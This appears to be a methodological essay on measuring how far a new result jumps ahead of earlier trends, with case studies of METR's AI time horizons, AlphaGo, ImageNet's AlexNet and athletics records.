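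The exponential trend doesn't match the earlier data, and the hyperbola leads to ships of infinite size. AI Impacts concedes that ship sizes must have left the hyperbola before long, and it had no explanation for why they followed one. Later records suggest the *Great Eastern* was about four decades ahead, since no ship exceeded it in length until 1899 or in gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) until 1901. That is roughly four times the hyperbolic answer and a tenth of the exponential one. It isn't a clean test of either curve, because the *Great Eastern* was a financial failure and may have discouraged others from building anything as large.

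### The dispute over METR's time horizons

The same question is behind a current argument about METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months.

How early or late a new model appears depends heavily on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-examination of METR's public data, gives GPT-4 (March 2023) a time horizon of 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) at around 110 minutes, and METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at 4 hours 49 minutes. If the first two models define the earlier trend, Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.9 years early on a linear curve, almost exactly on time on an exponential one, and about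 seven months late on a hyperbolic one, where horizons would have become infinite in May 2025.

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On the exponential trend, that range puts the model anywhere from seven months late to eleven months early. The choice between a linear and an exponential trend changes the answer more than this measurement error does.

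Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data fit a slowdown equally well. Of the 28 models that METR had tested on 170 tasks, they used the 15 it had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). They fitted a logistic curve to these, adjusting its ceiling, steepness and inflection point, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, which was already in the past. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve, but had placed the inflection point far in the future.

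Ge and colleagues measured fit by the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the curve and the horizons. It was 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. METR had used R², the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for, and reported 0.98 for its exponential, close to the maximum of 1.

Comparing these two numbers can't settle the question, because they come from different scales. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, and Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves. Suppose a curve gives 8 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 4, and 120 minutes for o3 instead of 110. In minutes, the squared error for o3 is about six times the one for GPT-4. On the logarithmic scale, the squared error for GPT-4 is more than sixty times the one for o3. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the latest few models,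 while a fit on the logarithmic scale gives the early models equal weight.

A straight line can also fit a curve with a high R² if the curve rises a long way. A straight line fitted to the perfect squares from 0 to 100 has an R² of 0.93, even though the squares curve upward. An R² of 0.98 shows that the logarithm of the horizon rises strongly and fairly evenly, but it doesn't rule out a gentle bend, which would change the forecast.

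Ge and colleagues then built a model that offers an explanation for the slowdown. It treats ability as the product of a base component and a reasoning component, which models gained when developers began training them to work through problems step by step. Each component follows its own logistic curve, with an estimated inflection point of November 2024 for the base component and June 2026 for reasoning. They also proved that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its midpoint, and then flattens. On this account, METR's exponential trend comes from a series of separate breakthroughs and will continue only if new ones arrive.

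The two-component model had a mean squared error of 204 with logistic components and 2,875 with exponential ones. Ge and colleagues took this to suggest that logistic growth is more plausible within their model. But the exponential version includes METR's simple exponential as a special case, in which reasoning contributes nothing, so it should fit at least as well if both are fitted by the same criterion. Its error is more than eight times that of METR's exponential because Ge and colleagues estimated it by a different method, from success and failure on individual tasks. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the curve and the fitting method. They acknowledge that such comparisons aren't fair, and note that their model has more parameters than METR's and that they tested it only on the data used to fit it.

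They said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. A position paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, makes the same argument under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and also argues for better methods of evaluating AI forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replied that every exponential must level off eventually, but not necessarily at the moment someone analyses it. It compared the paper with official forecasts of solar power, which kept predicting a levelling off that didn't come, and with United Nations projections of birth rates. It also reproduced a chart showing that the next model released after the analysis did not follow the fitted curve.

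A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. o3 came out seven weeks before the fitted inflection with a horizon of about 110 minutes, so the ceiling must have been roughly four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, was about 12 hours. The fitted curve never reaches 12 hours, so Opus 4.6's jump size relative to it is infinite. This is strong evidence against that ceiling but not against every S-curve, because an analyst can refit the curve with a higher ceiling and a later inflection, and it will again match the past.

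Astral Codex Ten suggested that people who know nothing about what drives a trend should assume by default that it will probably last about as long again as it has so far. If the scaling of AI began in 2019, the trend is about seven years old, so the median expectation is another seven. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22%. The result depends on when the trend last changed, which is disputed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a recent acceleration on three of four measures. If the present trend began in 2024, it is only about two years old, and the chance of a change within two more years is 50%. The rule also doesn't indicate whether the change will be a slowdown or a speed-up.

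METR's individual task results don't settle the shape either. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's newer data, with models up to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, fitted four kinds of curve: steady doubling, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. All four predicted left-out task results almost equally well, differing by at most about 6 points on a standard measure of predictive accuracy and sharing a Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast) of 0.067. Yet the levelling-off curve almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three did. Adding models back to 2019 didn't separate the four, although every smooth curve fitted a bend around 2024 poorly. Leaving out one task result at a time tests how well a curve fills gaps among existing models, so a good score gives little information about how well it predicts future ones.

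METR claims less than many readers of its chart do. It defends the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months, and the extrapolation of that line to a one-month horizon in 2030. It argues that the slope is robust because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. METR accepts that there is a good argument that growth will become faster than exponential, since a system that could do any task would have an infinite horizon, but it adds that there is little data on how sharply growth would speed up. In the AI Futures group's forecasting model, changing only the assumption about this speed-up can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

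### Ranks without distances

There may be no right curve to find, because a benchmark may rank systems without measuring how far apart they are. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness works this way. Diamond scores 10 and corundum 9 because diamond scratches corundum, but the difference in hardness between them is much larger than the difference between minerals that score 2 and 3. Any other set of rising numbers would rank the minerals equally well.

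If benchmark scores only rank systems, every transformation that keeps the order is equally legitimate, and nothing in the data favors one over another. In one extreme case, if an analyst measured image recognition by one divided by the cube of the error rate, AlexNet's jump would be 11.4 years, above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. If the analyst instead raised the error rate to the tenth power, AlexNet would be about four months late. Both measures rank the contest's winners in the same order as the raw error rate. People reject the tenth power because they believe that a point of error is harder to remove when few errors remain, but that can't be learned from the scores alone.

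Time horizons have the advantage of being measured in minutes of human work, which have a real zero and a real unit, so it makes sense to say that one task is twice as long as another. But a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. A task slightly beyond someone's skill can take them many times longer, so a steady gain in skill could appear as an exponential gain in minutes. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon goes with roughly 6 more percentage points of tasks solved, so the same models' progress is close to a straight line when measured in percentage of tasks solved and exponential when measured in minutes.

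The time humans take on a task is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that the logarithm of human time tracks AI difficulty well across METR's 228 tasks, but with a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. As horizons pass through that range, progress could seem to speed up or slow down because of the measure. Horizons also depend on the type of task, and METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work.

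Some findings don't depend on the scale, including whether a result is a record and when systems first reached a given level. An ImageNet winner first got below 20% error in 2012, whether the analyst plots the error, its logarithm or its reciprocal. The gap between two such dates is also the same on every scale, so if one group of developers reaches a level in March and another reaches it the following March, the lag is always a year. An analyst can also bracket the date for a level that lies between two dated results. The winning error fell below 27% between the 2010 and 2011 contests, though the estimated month depends on the curve.

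Extrapolating past the observed scores is a serious problem for estimating jump sizes. To find out when the earlier trend would have reached a new record, the analyst has to extend it into scores that no system had achieved. More earlier results help determine the transformation of the scores up to the old record, but they don't constrain it beyond that point. Constraining it there requires an assumption, such as that the curve stays smooth or that each halving of the error is about equally hard.

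The lead can be measured without such an assumption once the rest of the field reaches the same level. That took about forty years for the *Great Eastern* and one year for AlexNet, since the 2013 winner had an error of 11.7%. But most of the 2013 entrants had switched to the kind of neural network that AlexNet used, so the one-year lead measures how fast they copied it, not how long the earlier methods would have needed to reach the same level.

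## How far back the trend should reach

Even after the analyst has chosen a curve, the estimated earlier rate depends on which earlier period the analyst fits it to. Only two contests came before AlexNet, so there was no choice of period. A benchmark with even four or five earlier results offers several possible periods, and the rates they give can differ by a factor of two or more.

### Noise and old speeds

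A short window follows the current speed of progress, but it contains few results, so each chance error has more effect on the estimated trend. Extending the window averages out these errors but may include years when progress was faster or slower.

Suppose a benchmark gets one result a year. Its score rose 2 points a year for six years, then 5 points a year for the last three. Each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the analyst estimates the current yearly gain from the first and last scores in the window. Over all nine years the score rose 27 points, so the estimate centres on 3 points a year, which is 2 points too low, although chance errors typically shift it by only 0.2. Over the last year alone, the estimate centres on the correct 5 points, but chance errors typically shift it by 2.1.

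The table combines both kinds of error for windows of different lengths. The last column repeats the calculation for a benchmark whose old speed was 4 points a year instead of 2.

| Window (years) | Typical error if the old speed was 2 | Typical error if the old speed was 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

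When the speed has more than doubled, the best window starts exactly where the speed changed. When it has risen by only a quarter, the best window includes some results from before the change, and even the nine-year window does as well as the three-year one. Old results are worth keeping unless the speed has changed a lot. That is probably why Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts kept improving as they used longer histories. But the analyst has to estimate the old speed and the date of the change from the same few results.

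### Three doubling times

In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. It found that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024.

These rates give three estimates of how early OpenAI's o3 was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes on the new tasks, and o3 followed on 16 April with 121 minutes, an increase of about 1.01 doublings in 51 days. At 196.5 days per doubling, that increase would take 199 days, so o3 came 148 days early.

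| Window starts | Doubling time (days) | o3's gain in days of progress | o3 ahead by (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 199 | 148 |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 132 | 81 |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 90 | 39 |

So o3 was either five months early or less than six weeks early, depending on the window. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which would put o3 between 57 and 112 days early. The estimates from the other two windows both fall outside that range, so reporting the interval for a single window leaves out a larger uncertainty. METR's intervals also account only for the uncertainty from its choice of tasks. They don't allow for a run of unusually good or bad models, and METR gave no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

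The two horizons are uncertain as well. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes and the one for o3 from 74 to 201, so they overlap from 74 to 106. This overlap exaggerates the doubt about which model is better, because both attempted the same tasks, and METR notes that errors in comparisons between models are a bit smaller than the separate intervals imply. The size of the gain is still uncertain. If o3's horizon was really 1.5 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 was 64 days ahead of the trend fitted from 2019, 26 days ahead of the one from 2023, and one day ahead of the one from 2024.

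The shorter windows were more sensitive to METR's change of tasks. On its older set of 170 tasks, the doubling times for the same three windows were 195.8, 165.3 and 108.9 days. The new tasks left the long-window figure almost unchanged but shortened the other two by about a fifth. METR attributed the shorter doubling time since 2023 to lower estimates for old models and higher ones for recent models. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Shifts of that size barely change the slope of a line that spans more than six years and about thirteen doublings, but they matter in a two-year window. METR also hadn't re-tested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and reusing their old values in the new fit helped keep the long-window figure stable.

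The end of a short window is also a weak point, because the newest models are the hardest to measure. In March 2026 METR removed a term from its curve-fitting that had made every model's success curve too shallow. This cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. If it applied in full to Claude Opus 4.5, the last model in the January table, it would remove about 5% of the doublings since GPT-4o in May 2024, but only 2 to 3% of those since GPT-2.

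Other reasonable choices also change the latest horizons. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours after the correction. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered that estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success lowered the 12-hour estimate to about 9 hours, even though this can only improve the model's record, because the fitted curve became steeper. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR acknowledges that if those estimates are consistently too long or too short, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

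### Results from after the jump

The 148, 81 and 39 days in the o3 example do not strictly measure how far o3 was ahead of its earlier trend, because METR fitted its doubling times to models released up to November 2025, including o3. An earlier trend can use only results from before the jump.

Including the new result pulls the trend towards it, which hides part of the jump. The invented benchmark with scores of 30, 34 and 50 had an earlier rate of 4 points a year and a jump size of 3 years. Including the 50 raises the rate to 10 points a year and shrinks the jump size to 0.6 years. Including later results that show fast progress has the same effect.

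METR's published values allow a rough correction using AI Impacts' endpoint method. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, time horizons doubled 4.1 times in 713 days, or once every 174 days, which puts o3 125 days ahead of the trend. Extending the calculation to Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, shortens the doubling time to 151 days and reduces o3's lead by 23 days, to 102.

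A window that starts in 2024 gives a very different answer from one that starts in 2023, even with later models left out. In METR's comparison runs, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 57 minutes. That is one doubling every 82 days, which puts o3 only 32 days ahead of the trend. Starting in 2023 gives a slower trend because horizons hardly moved that year, from 3.5 minutes for the March version of GPT-4 to 3.6 minutes for the November version.

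The shorter window also depends heavily on GPT-4o. Its interval runs from 3 to 10 minutes, and moving its estimate between those limits changes o3's lead from 17 to 65 days.

Models released after o3 are good evidence about whether it was part of a steady acceleration that began in 2024, but they don't help estimate how surprised a careful observer should have been on the day o3 came out.

### Choosing where the window starts

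The simplest way to choose where the trend starts is by eye. In an example from AI Impacts, a measure is basically flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbs steeply, so the trend used to judge a 1992 result starts in 1967. Few people would object to that choice, but short benchmark histories are rarely so clear, and the person choosing usually already knows how large the new result is. An analyst can find reasons to include a slow early year if they think the result is a breakthrough, or to leave it out if they don't.

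A statistical test reduces this freedom. The analyst fits one straight line to the whole history, then a line that may bend once, at the breakpoint that gives the best fit. The bent line always fits at least as well because it has two extra adjustable numbers, the second slope and the date of the bend. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each adjustable number to a measure of the error, and the analyst chooses the line with the lower total. With eleven results, the bent line must cut the squared error by at least 35% to be chosen.

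An informal online analysis applied this test to METR's record-setting models, using the logarithm of the horizon, and the bent line had the better BIC. To check whether a few models were responsible, the analyst dropped a random 20% of the models a few thousand times and compared the fits each time. The bent line still looked clearly better, and the date of the bend was fairly stable. The median date was late April 2024, and in half of the runs it fell between late February and early May of that year. In the earliest 5% of runs, it fell at the start of 2023 or before.

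This is reasonable evidence that METR's data contain a bend in early 2024, and it supports a window that starts there. But every run reused the same models and tasks, so dropping models can't reveal a shared error. Beating a single line is also a weak test, because a line with one sharp bend will usually do so whenever growth has sped up, even if the speed-up was gradual and had no single starting date.

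On shorter histories the test fails altogether. A line with one bend can pass exactly through any three results by bending at the middle one. Its squared error is then zero, and because BIC uses the logarithm of that error, the bent line beats the straight one by an infinite margin whatever the scores are. With four evenly spaced results, the bent line fits exactly by chance about 27% of the time, even if progress is perfectly steady and the errors are ordinary noise. Two to five earlier results on a benchmark are therefore too few to locate its breakpoint.

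AI Impacts used a rule of thumb instead. After one unusually fast result, its researchers generally kept the old trend. After two in a row, they started a new, faster trend and compared a third fast result with that.

Suppose a benchmark's yearly scores run 10, 12, 14, 16, 26, 36 and 46. The rise from 16 to 26 would have taken 5 years at the earlier rate of 2 points a year, but it took 1, so the jump size is 4 years. The sizes of the next two jumps depend on when the analyst restarts the trend.

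| New trend starts after | Jump size of the 26 | Jump size of the 36 | Jump size of the 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fast result | 4.0 years | 0 | 0 |
| Two fast results (AI Impacts) | 4.0 years | 1.5 years | 0 |
| Never | 4.0 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |

The score of 36 is a jump under AI Impacts' rule but exactly on trend for an analyst who restarts the trend at once. Under the rule, the jump is smaller than the one at 26 because the average from the first score to the last now includes the first fast year, which raises the earlier rate from 2 to 4 points a year. An analyst who kept the rate at 2 would find another 4-year jump.

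Waiting for a second fast result makes sense when a single one could be a fluke. But the count of jumps then depends partly on the rule, since each change to a faster speed will tend to produce two jumps before the trend restarts. The rule also sets no minimum time between the two results. They might be decades apart in AI Impacts' long histories, but on an AI benchmark two developers can release record-setting models in the same month, and the trend would restart before anyone knew whether the new speed would last.

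### How long a trend should last

Choosing a window also involves a guess about the future. If a result came one year after the previous one and we call it a 3-year jump, we are assuming that the earlier trend would have continued for four years after the previous result. Astral Codex Ten's default is that a trend nobody understands will probably last about as long again as it already has, and we can use this to estimate the probability that the trend would have lasted that long.

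The reasoning is that we usually observe a process at an ordinary moment, rather than just before it ends. In the blog's example, a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, while one that erupted ten minutes ago may well do so. Under the blog's version of the rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 64% chance, or 7/(7 + 4), of lasting four more years, and a two-year-old trend has a 33% chance. By this rule, a jump size of 3 years on a two-year-old benchmark relies on a trend that would probably change before the three years are up.

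The rule is a poor guide to new benchmarks, though, because it works only if we observe a benchmark at a random moment in its life. According to METR, most benchmark developers choose tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Scores therefore start low and can be expected to climb for only a short time. For example, GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum score on FrontierMath Tier 4 after fourteen months. The rule would have given the trend an even chance of lasting another fourteen months, but at their average speed the scores would have reached the maximum in only eleven more days.

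A trend can also be older than the benchmark used to measure it. Models were improving at mathematics long before Tier 4 existed, and an analyst might reasonably assume that they would keep improving after the scores stopped showing it. In that case the relevant age is how long AI has been improving at mathematics, and the evidence for that has to come from other tests.

The rule can't choose the window either, because it needs the start of the current trend as an input. Astral Codex Ten also offers it only for cases of true ignorance, which excludes an analyst who knows that scores are near the benchmark's maximum or that a new method has just arrived.

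### AlphaGo

A disagreement about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, came in large part from the choice of window. In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five games of a formal match against Fan Hui, the European champion. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a head start. When DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, called it a break of at least a decade from the trend in computer Go and took it as a sign that advanced AI might arrive soon. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought the win might be a few years ahead of schedule at most.

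Yudkowsky attributed the figure of a decade to DeepMind's paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). The paper reports only that people had previously thought such a win was "at least a decade away", and it fits no trend to earlier programs. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, adds that nobody had surveyed experts properly and that some had expected the win much sooner.

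To measure the jump against a trend, an analyst needs a scale of playing strength that covers earlier programs. Amateur Go ranks rise from 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan for strong players. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and programs played strong humans with such handicaps for decades. The website computer-go.info lists these games by date.

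computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* gives a way to place them on one scale. It treats one amateur rank as one stone and a professional rank as a third of a stone, so that a 9-dan professional is equal to a 9-dan amateur. It also counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½. The table applies this to four wins by leading programs. On this scale 1 dan is 1, 1 kyu is 0 and 2 kyu is −1.

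| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | HandTalk | trainees, about 6 dan | 11 stones | −4.5 |
| August 2008 | MoGo | 8-dan professional | 9 stones | 0.2 |
| March 2012 | Zen | 9-dan professional | 4 stones | 5.5 |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | 9-dan professional | 4 stones | 5.5 |

Go programs gained more than five stones between 2008 and 2012 and then stalled. The program Zen also rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 on KGS, an online Go server, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that programs then improved little beyond 4 or 5 dan, despite much effort by researchers.

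AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, shows only that it was stronger than about 6.7 on this scale. DeepMind's games between programs are more informative. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo gave the program Crazy Stone a four-stone head start and still won 77% of the games. The head start is worth 3.5 stones. Silver and colleagues equate a 79% winning rate with a lead of roughly one rank, so 77% adds about 0.9, making AlphaGo about 4.4 stones stronger than Crazy Stone. Crazy Stone had beaten a 9-dan professional with a four-stone head start in 2014 and lost to another with a three-stone head start in 2015. A fair estimate of its strength is therefore 5.5, which puts AlphaGo at about 9.9.

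With the March 2015 game as the last earlier result, less than seven months had passed. The jump size then depends on the window.

| Window for the earlier rate | Stones a year | AlphaGo's jump size |
|---|---|---|
| November 1997 to August 2008 | 0.43 | 9.6 years |
| November 1997 to March 2015 | 0.58 | 7.1 years |
| August 2008 to March 2015 | 0.81 | 4.9 years |
| August 2008 to March 2012 | 1.48 | 2.4 years |
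| March 2012 to March 2015 | 0 | no limit |

The jump amounts to a decade or more of progress only if the earlier rate was below about 0.42 stones a year. Progress was slow enough during the stall after 2012 and almost slow enough from 1997 to 2008. But there was good reason to think the older rate no longer applied, because those years came before programs had fully adopted Monte Carlo tree search, a method of choosing moves by playing out thousands of partly random games, which spread from 2006 and started the fast period. Yudkowsky's reading therefore depends on taking the trend from the stall, which puts no upper limit on the jump and makes "at least a decade" an understatement.

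Brundage's reading depends on including the fast period. He noted that Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was one year off. Brundage granted that the later slowdown would probably have led Yamashita to a later date. He also pointed to a new burst of progress just before the announcement, as other teams added neural networks to their programs. Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, but AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui three months earlier, so Zen's result can't belong to the earlier trend. It is better evidence that the whole field was about to speed up.

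The window from August 2008 to March 2015 is probably the fairest, because by late 2015 an analyst had reason to doubt both the fast rate and the idea that progress had ended for good. It gives a jump of about five years, but that figure is rough because each strength estimate comes from one or two games, and a program can win with a given handicap by luck. The longest possible window wouldn't help, because the early data are poor and the period ends with AlphaGo's own wins in 2017. Over that period, Grace (2020) found in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to superhuman.

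Differences in hardware make all of these estimates less certain. AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui, while programs at a 2014 event ran on laptops. AlphaGo's multi-machine version beat its single-machine version 77% of the time, an advantage that would add another 0.6 to 1.6 years to the three middle rows of the table. The newer program didn't always have more computing power, though. MoGo won in 2008 on a supercomputer with 3,200 cores, and Zen won in 2012 on 22 cores.

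The size of AlphaGo's jump also depends on which earlier game counts as the last result. If only records count, the last one on this scale is Zen's win in March 2012, because DolBaram merely equalled it three years later. At the fast rate of 1.48 stones a year, programs would have gained about 5.3 stones between Zen's win and October 2015 and reached 10.8. AlphaGo on many machines was about that strong, so it was almost exactly on the trend measured from Zen's record.

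## Records only or all submissions

Keeping only records removes DolBaram's 2015 win from the history of computer Go, along with the evidence that programmers spent the three years after Zen's win trying to improve and mostly failing.

A record-only series includes only results that were records when they appeared, while an all-submission series includes every submitted result. The records show how the best system improved, which matters to someone asking when a machine could first do a task. The full list shows how the field did, including how good a typical system was and how much systems differed.

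A series of records is the natural basis for measuring a jump, because it compares a new best result with earlier best results. AI Impacts used this approach to estimate AlexNet's jump at 3, 4 or 6 years of progress. But the best result in a contest also depends on how many people entered and who they were, which a list of records doesn't include.

### What records hide and what submissions add

If three years pass without a new record, a record-only series looks the same whether forty teams tried and failed or nobody entered, though forty failures are much better evidence that progress had stalled. It also omits the spread of results. A new system that leads by ten points is more surprising when the earlier scores were close together than when they ranged over fifty points.

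Keeping every submission brings in results that are poor evidence of the state of the art. ImageNet's results page for 2012 lists 16 submissions to the image-labelling task from six teams. Four came from LEAR-XRCE, which was testing a very simple method that gives each image the label whose average example it most resembles. For two of the four, the group learned its measure of resemblance from the 2010 contest's images and used the 2012 images only to calculate the averages. These two had the highest error rates of the year, 38.0% and 41.0%, but the group was not trying to build the best possible labeller.

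Other entries are probably accidents. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) lists a 2014 team with an error rate of 99.5%, the same rate a system would get by guessing five of the thousand labels at random.

Counting submissions also gives more weight to teams that submit more often. The University of Tokyo's team entered four variants of one system in 2012, all with error rates between 26.2% and 27.0%. Russakovsky and colleagues avoid this by listing only each team's best result, but each row of their tables is then a record among that team's submissions.

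### How the best rises without any progress

Suppose every submission is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution of scores, so entrants aren't getting better. The best score so far will still tend to rise, because each new submission is another chance to beat it.

To calculate how fast, take N submissions and consider one that scores x. It is the best if the other N − 1 all score below x, which has probability F(x)^(N − 1), where F(x) is the share of the distribution below x. Any of the N submissions could be the best one. If f(x) is the density of the distribution, meaning how common scores near x are, then

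**expected best = N × ∫ x F(x)^(N − 1) f(x) dx**

The nth submission is a record if it is the highest of the first n. Each of those n is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1/n. The expected number of records among N submissions is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N, as *Extremes and Records* (2019) explains, which grows roughly like the logarithm of N. The table gives the expected number of records and the expected best, using a normal distribution for the expected best.

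| Submissions | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Expected number of records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.5 |

A surge in participation can therefore produce a jump. Suppose scores on a benchmark have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and entrants never improve. Ten teams enter in the first year and ten more in the second. Someone then offers a large prize, and 1,000 more teams enter in the third. The expected best score so far rises from 65.4 to 68.7 and then to 82.5. The earlier rate is 3.3 points a year, the third-year gain is 13.8 points, and the jump size is 3.2 years.

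Whether a higher top score from more submissions counts as progress depends on why scores vary. If some systems are better than others, the best of 1,000 is a better system than the best of ten, and people can use it, even though methods have not improved on average. If the variation is test error, the best score is partly luck and will tend to fall on a retest. On the invented benchmark with a standard error of 1.5 points, 100 systems with a true score of 34% would produce a top score of about 37.8% if their errors were independent. That is almost a year of progress at the earlier rate of 4 points a year.

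Athletics has a longer history of this effect. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2002), in *Trends and random fluctuations in athletics*, estimated the records expected without systematic progress and compared them with what athletes achieved. Only 4 of 22 disciplines had improved systematically. Their longer paper, *Evolution of Athletic Records* (2007), describes the method. For each event, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the men's annual best results at the German championships from 1973 to 1984, then used the formula above to predict the best result of the next twelve years.

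In the 100 metres, the annual best had averaged 10.35 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.12. The predicted best for 1985 to 1996 was 10.15 seconds, and the actual best was 10.16. In the 110-metre hurdles, the prediction was 13.58 seconds and the actual best was 13.05, well beyond what chance would explain. The other three events with clear progress were the discus and the two walking races. In the worldwide results, which draw on many more athletes, 20–50% of events showed true improvement.

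Adding participants is equivalent to compressing the time axis, because more draws arrive each year. Another test for real progress is therefore whether records fall more often than the growth in participation would predict. *Records in a changing world* describes an analysis of Olympic records by Yang, who estimated that the pool of athletes grew by about 8% between Games. If athletes never improved, the chance of a record at each Games would equal the new athletes' share of all athletes so far, which settles at about 7%. Records fell too often for growth in the pool alone to explain them.

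AI systems clearly improve, so the unchanging distribution is only a baseline for AI benchmarks. It is useful for short histories because the first few records are the ones most likely to arise by chance.

### ImageNet with every team included

Eleven teams entered the ImageNet contest in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012. If nobody had been improving and each team's score were an independent draw from the same distribution, the 2011 contest would have had a 4 in 15 chance (27%) of producing a record, and the 2012 contest a 6 in 21 chance (29%). The estimated rate of progress before AlexNet comes entirely from the 2011 record, which on its own is weak evidence of any progress.

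The other teams' results provide more evidence. The table gives the winning, second-best and median error rates for each year, along with the size of the 2012 jump calculated from each row on a linear scale.

| Result | 2010 (%) | 2011 (%) | 2012 (%) | Gain in 2011 | Gain in 2012 | Jump size (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Runner-up | 33.6 | 31.0 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
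| Median team | 58.3 | 33.5 | 27.1 | 24.8 | 6.4 | −0.7 |

The winners' row shows AlexNet's jump. The runners-up also beat their earlier trend in 2012, though by less, so the field was moving a little faster even without AlexNet. But the median team fell about nine months behind its trend.

That median trend mostly reflects which teams entered. Seven of the eleven teams in 2010 got more than half of the images wrong, and only one of those seven came back in 2011. Losing the other six would have cut the median error sharply even if no system had improved. A straight line fitted to the results of all 15 teams from 2010 and 2011 has the same problem. It falls by 21 percentage points a year and predicts an average error of 14.9% for 2012, which would make AlexNet, at 16.4%, slightly worse than an average entry. But the other five teams that year had errors between 26.2% and 34.5%.

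The winners' row excludes the weak teams, but it depends on two teams' decisions to enter. The 2011 winner was XRCE, Xerox's European research centre. If XRCE had not entered, the best 2011 result would have been the University of Amsterdam's 31.0%, which is worse than the 2010 winner's 28.2%. The record would not have improved, so the earlier rate would have been zero, and AlexNet's jump, measured in years of earlier progress, would have had no upper limit.

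Now suppose that XRCE had entered and the 2010 winner, a team from NEC and two American universities, had not. The best result would have gone from 33.6%, XRCE's runner-up result in 2010, to 25.8%, a gain of 7.8 points. AlexNet's gain of 9.4 points would then have equaled 1.2 years of progress, and its jump size would have been about 0.2 years. Removing one team from the history changes the jump size from 2.9 years to about 0.2 years or to infinity, depending on the team.

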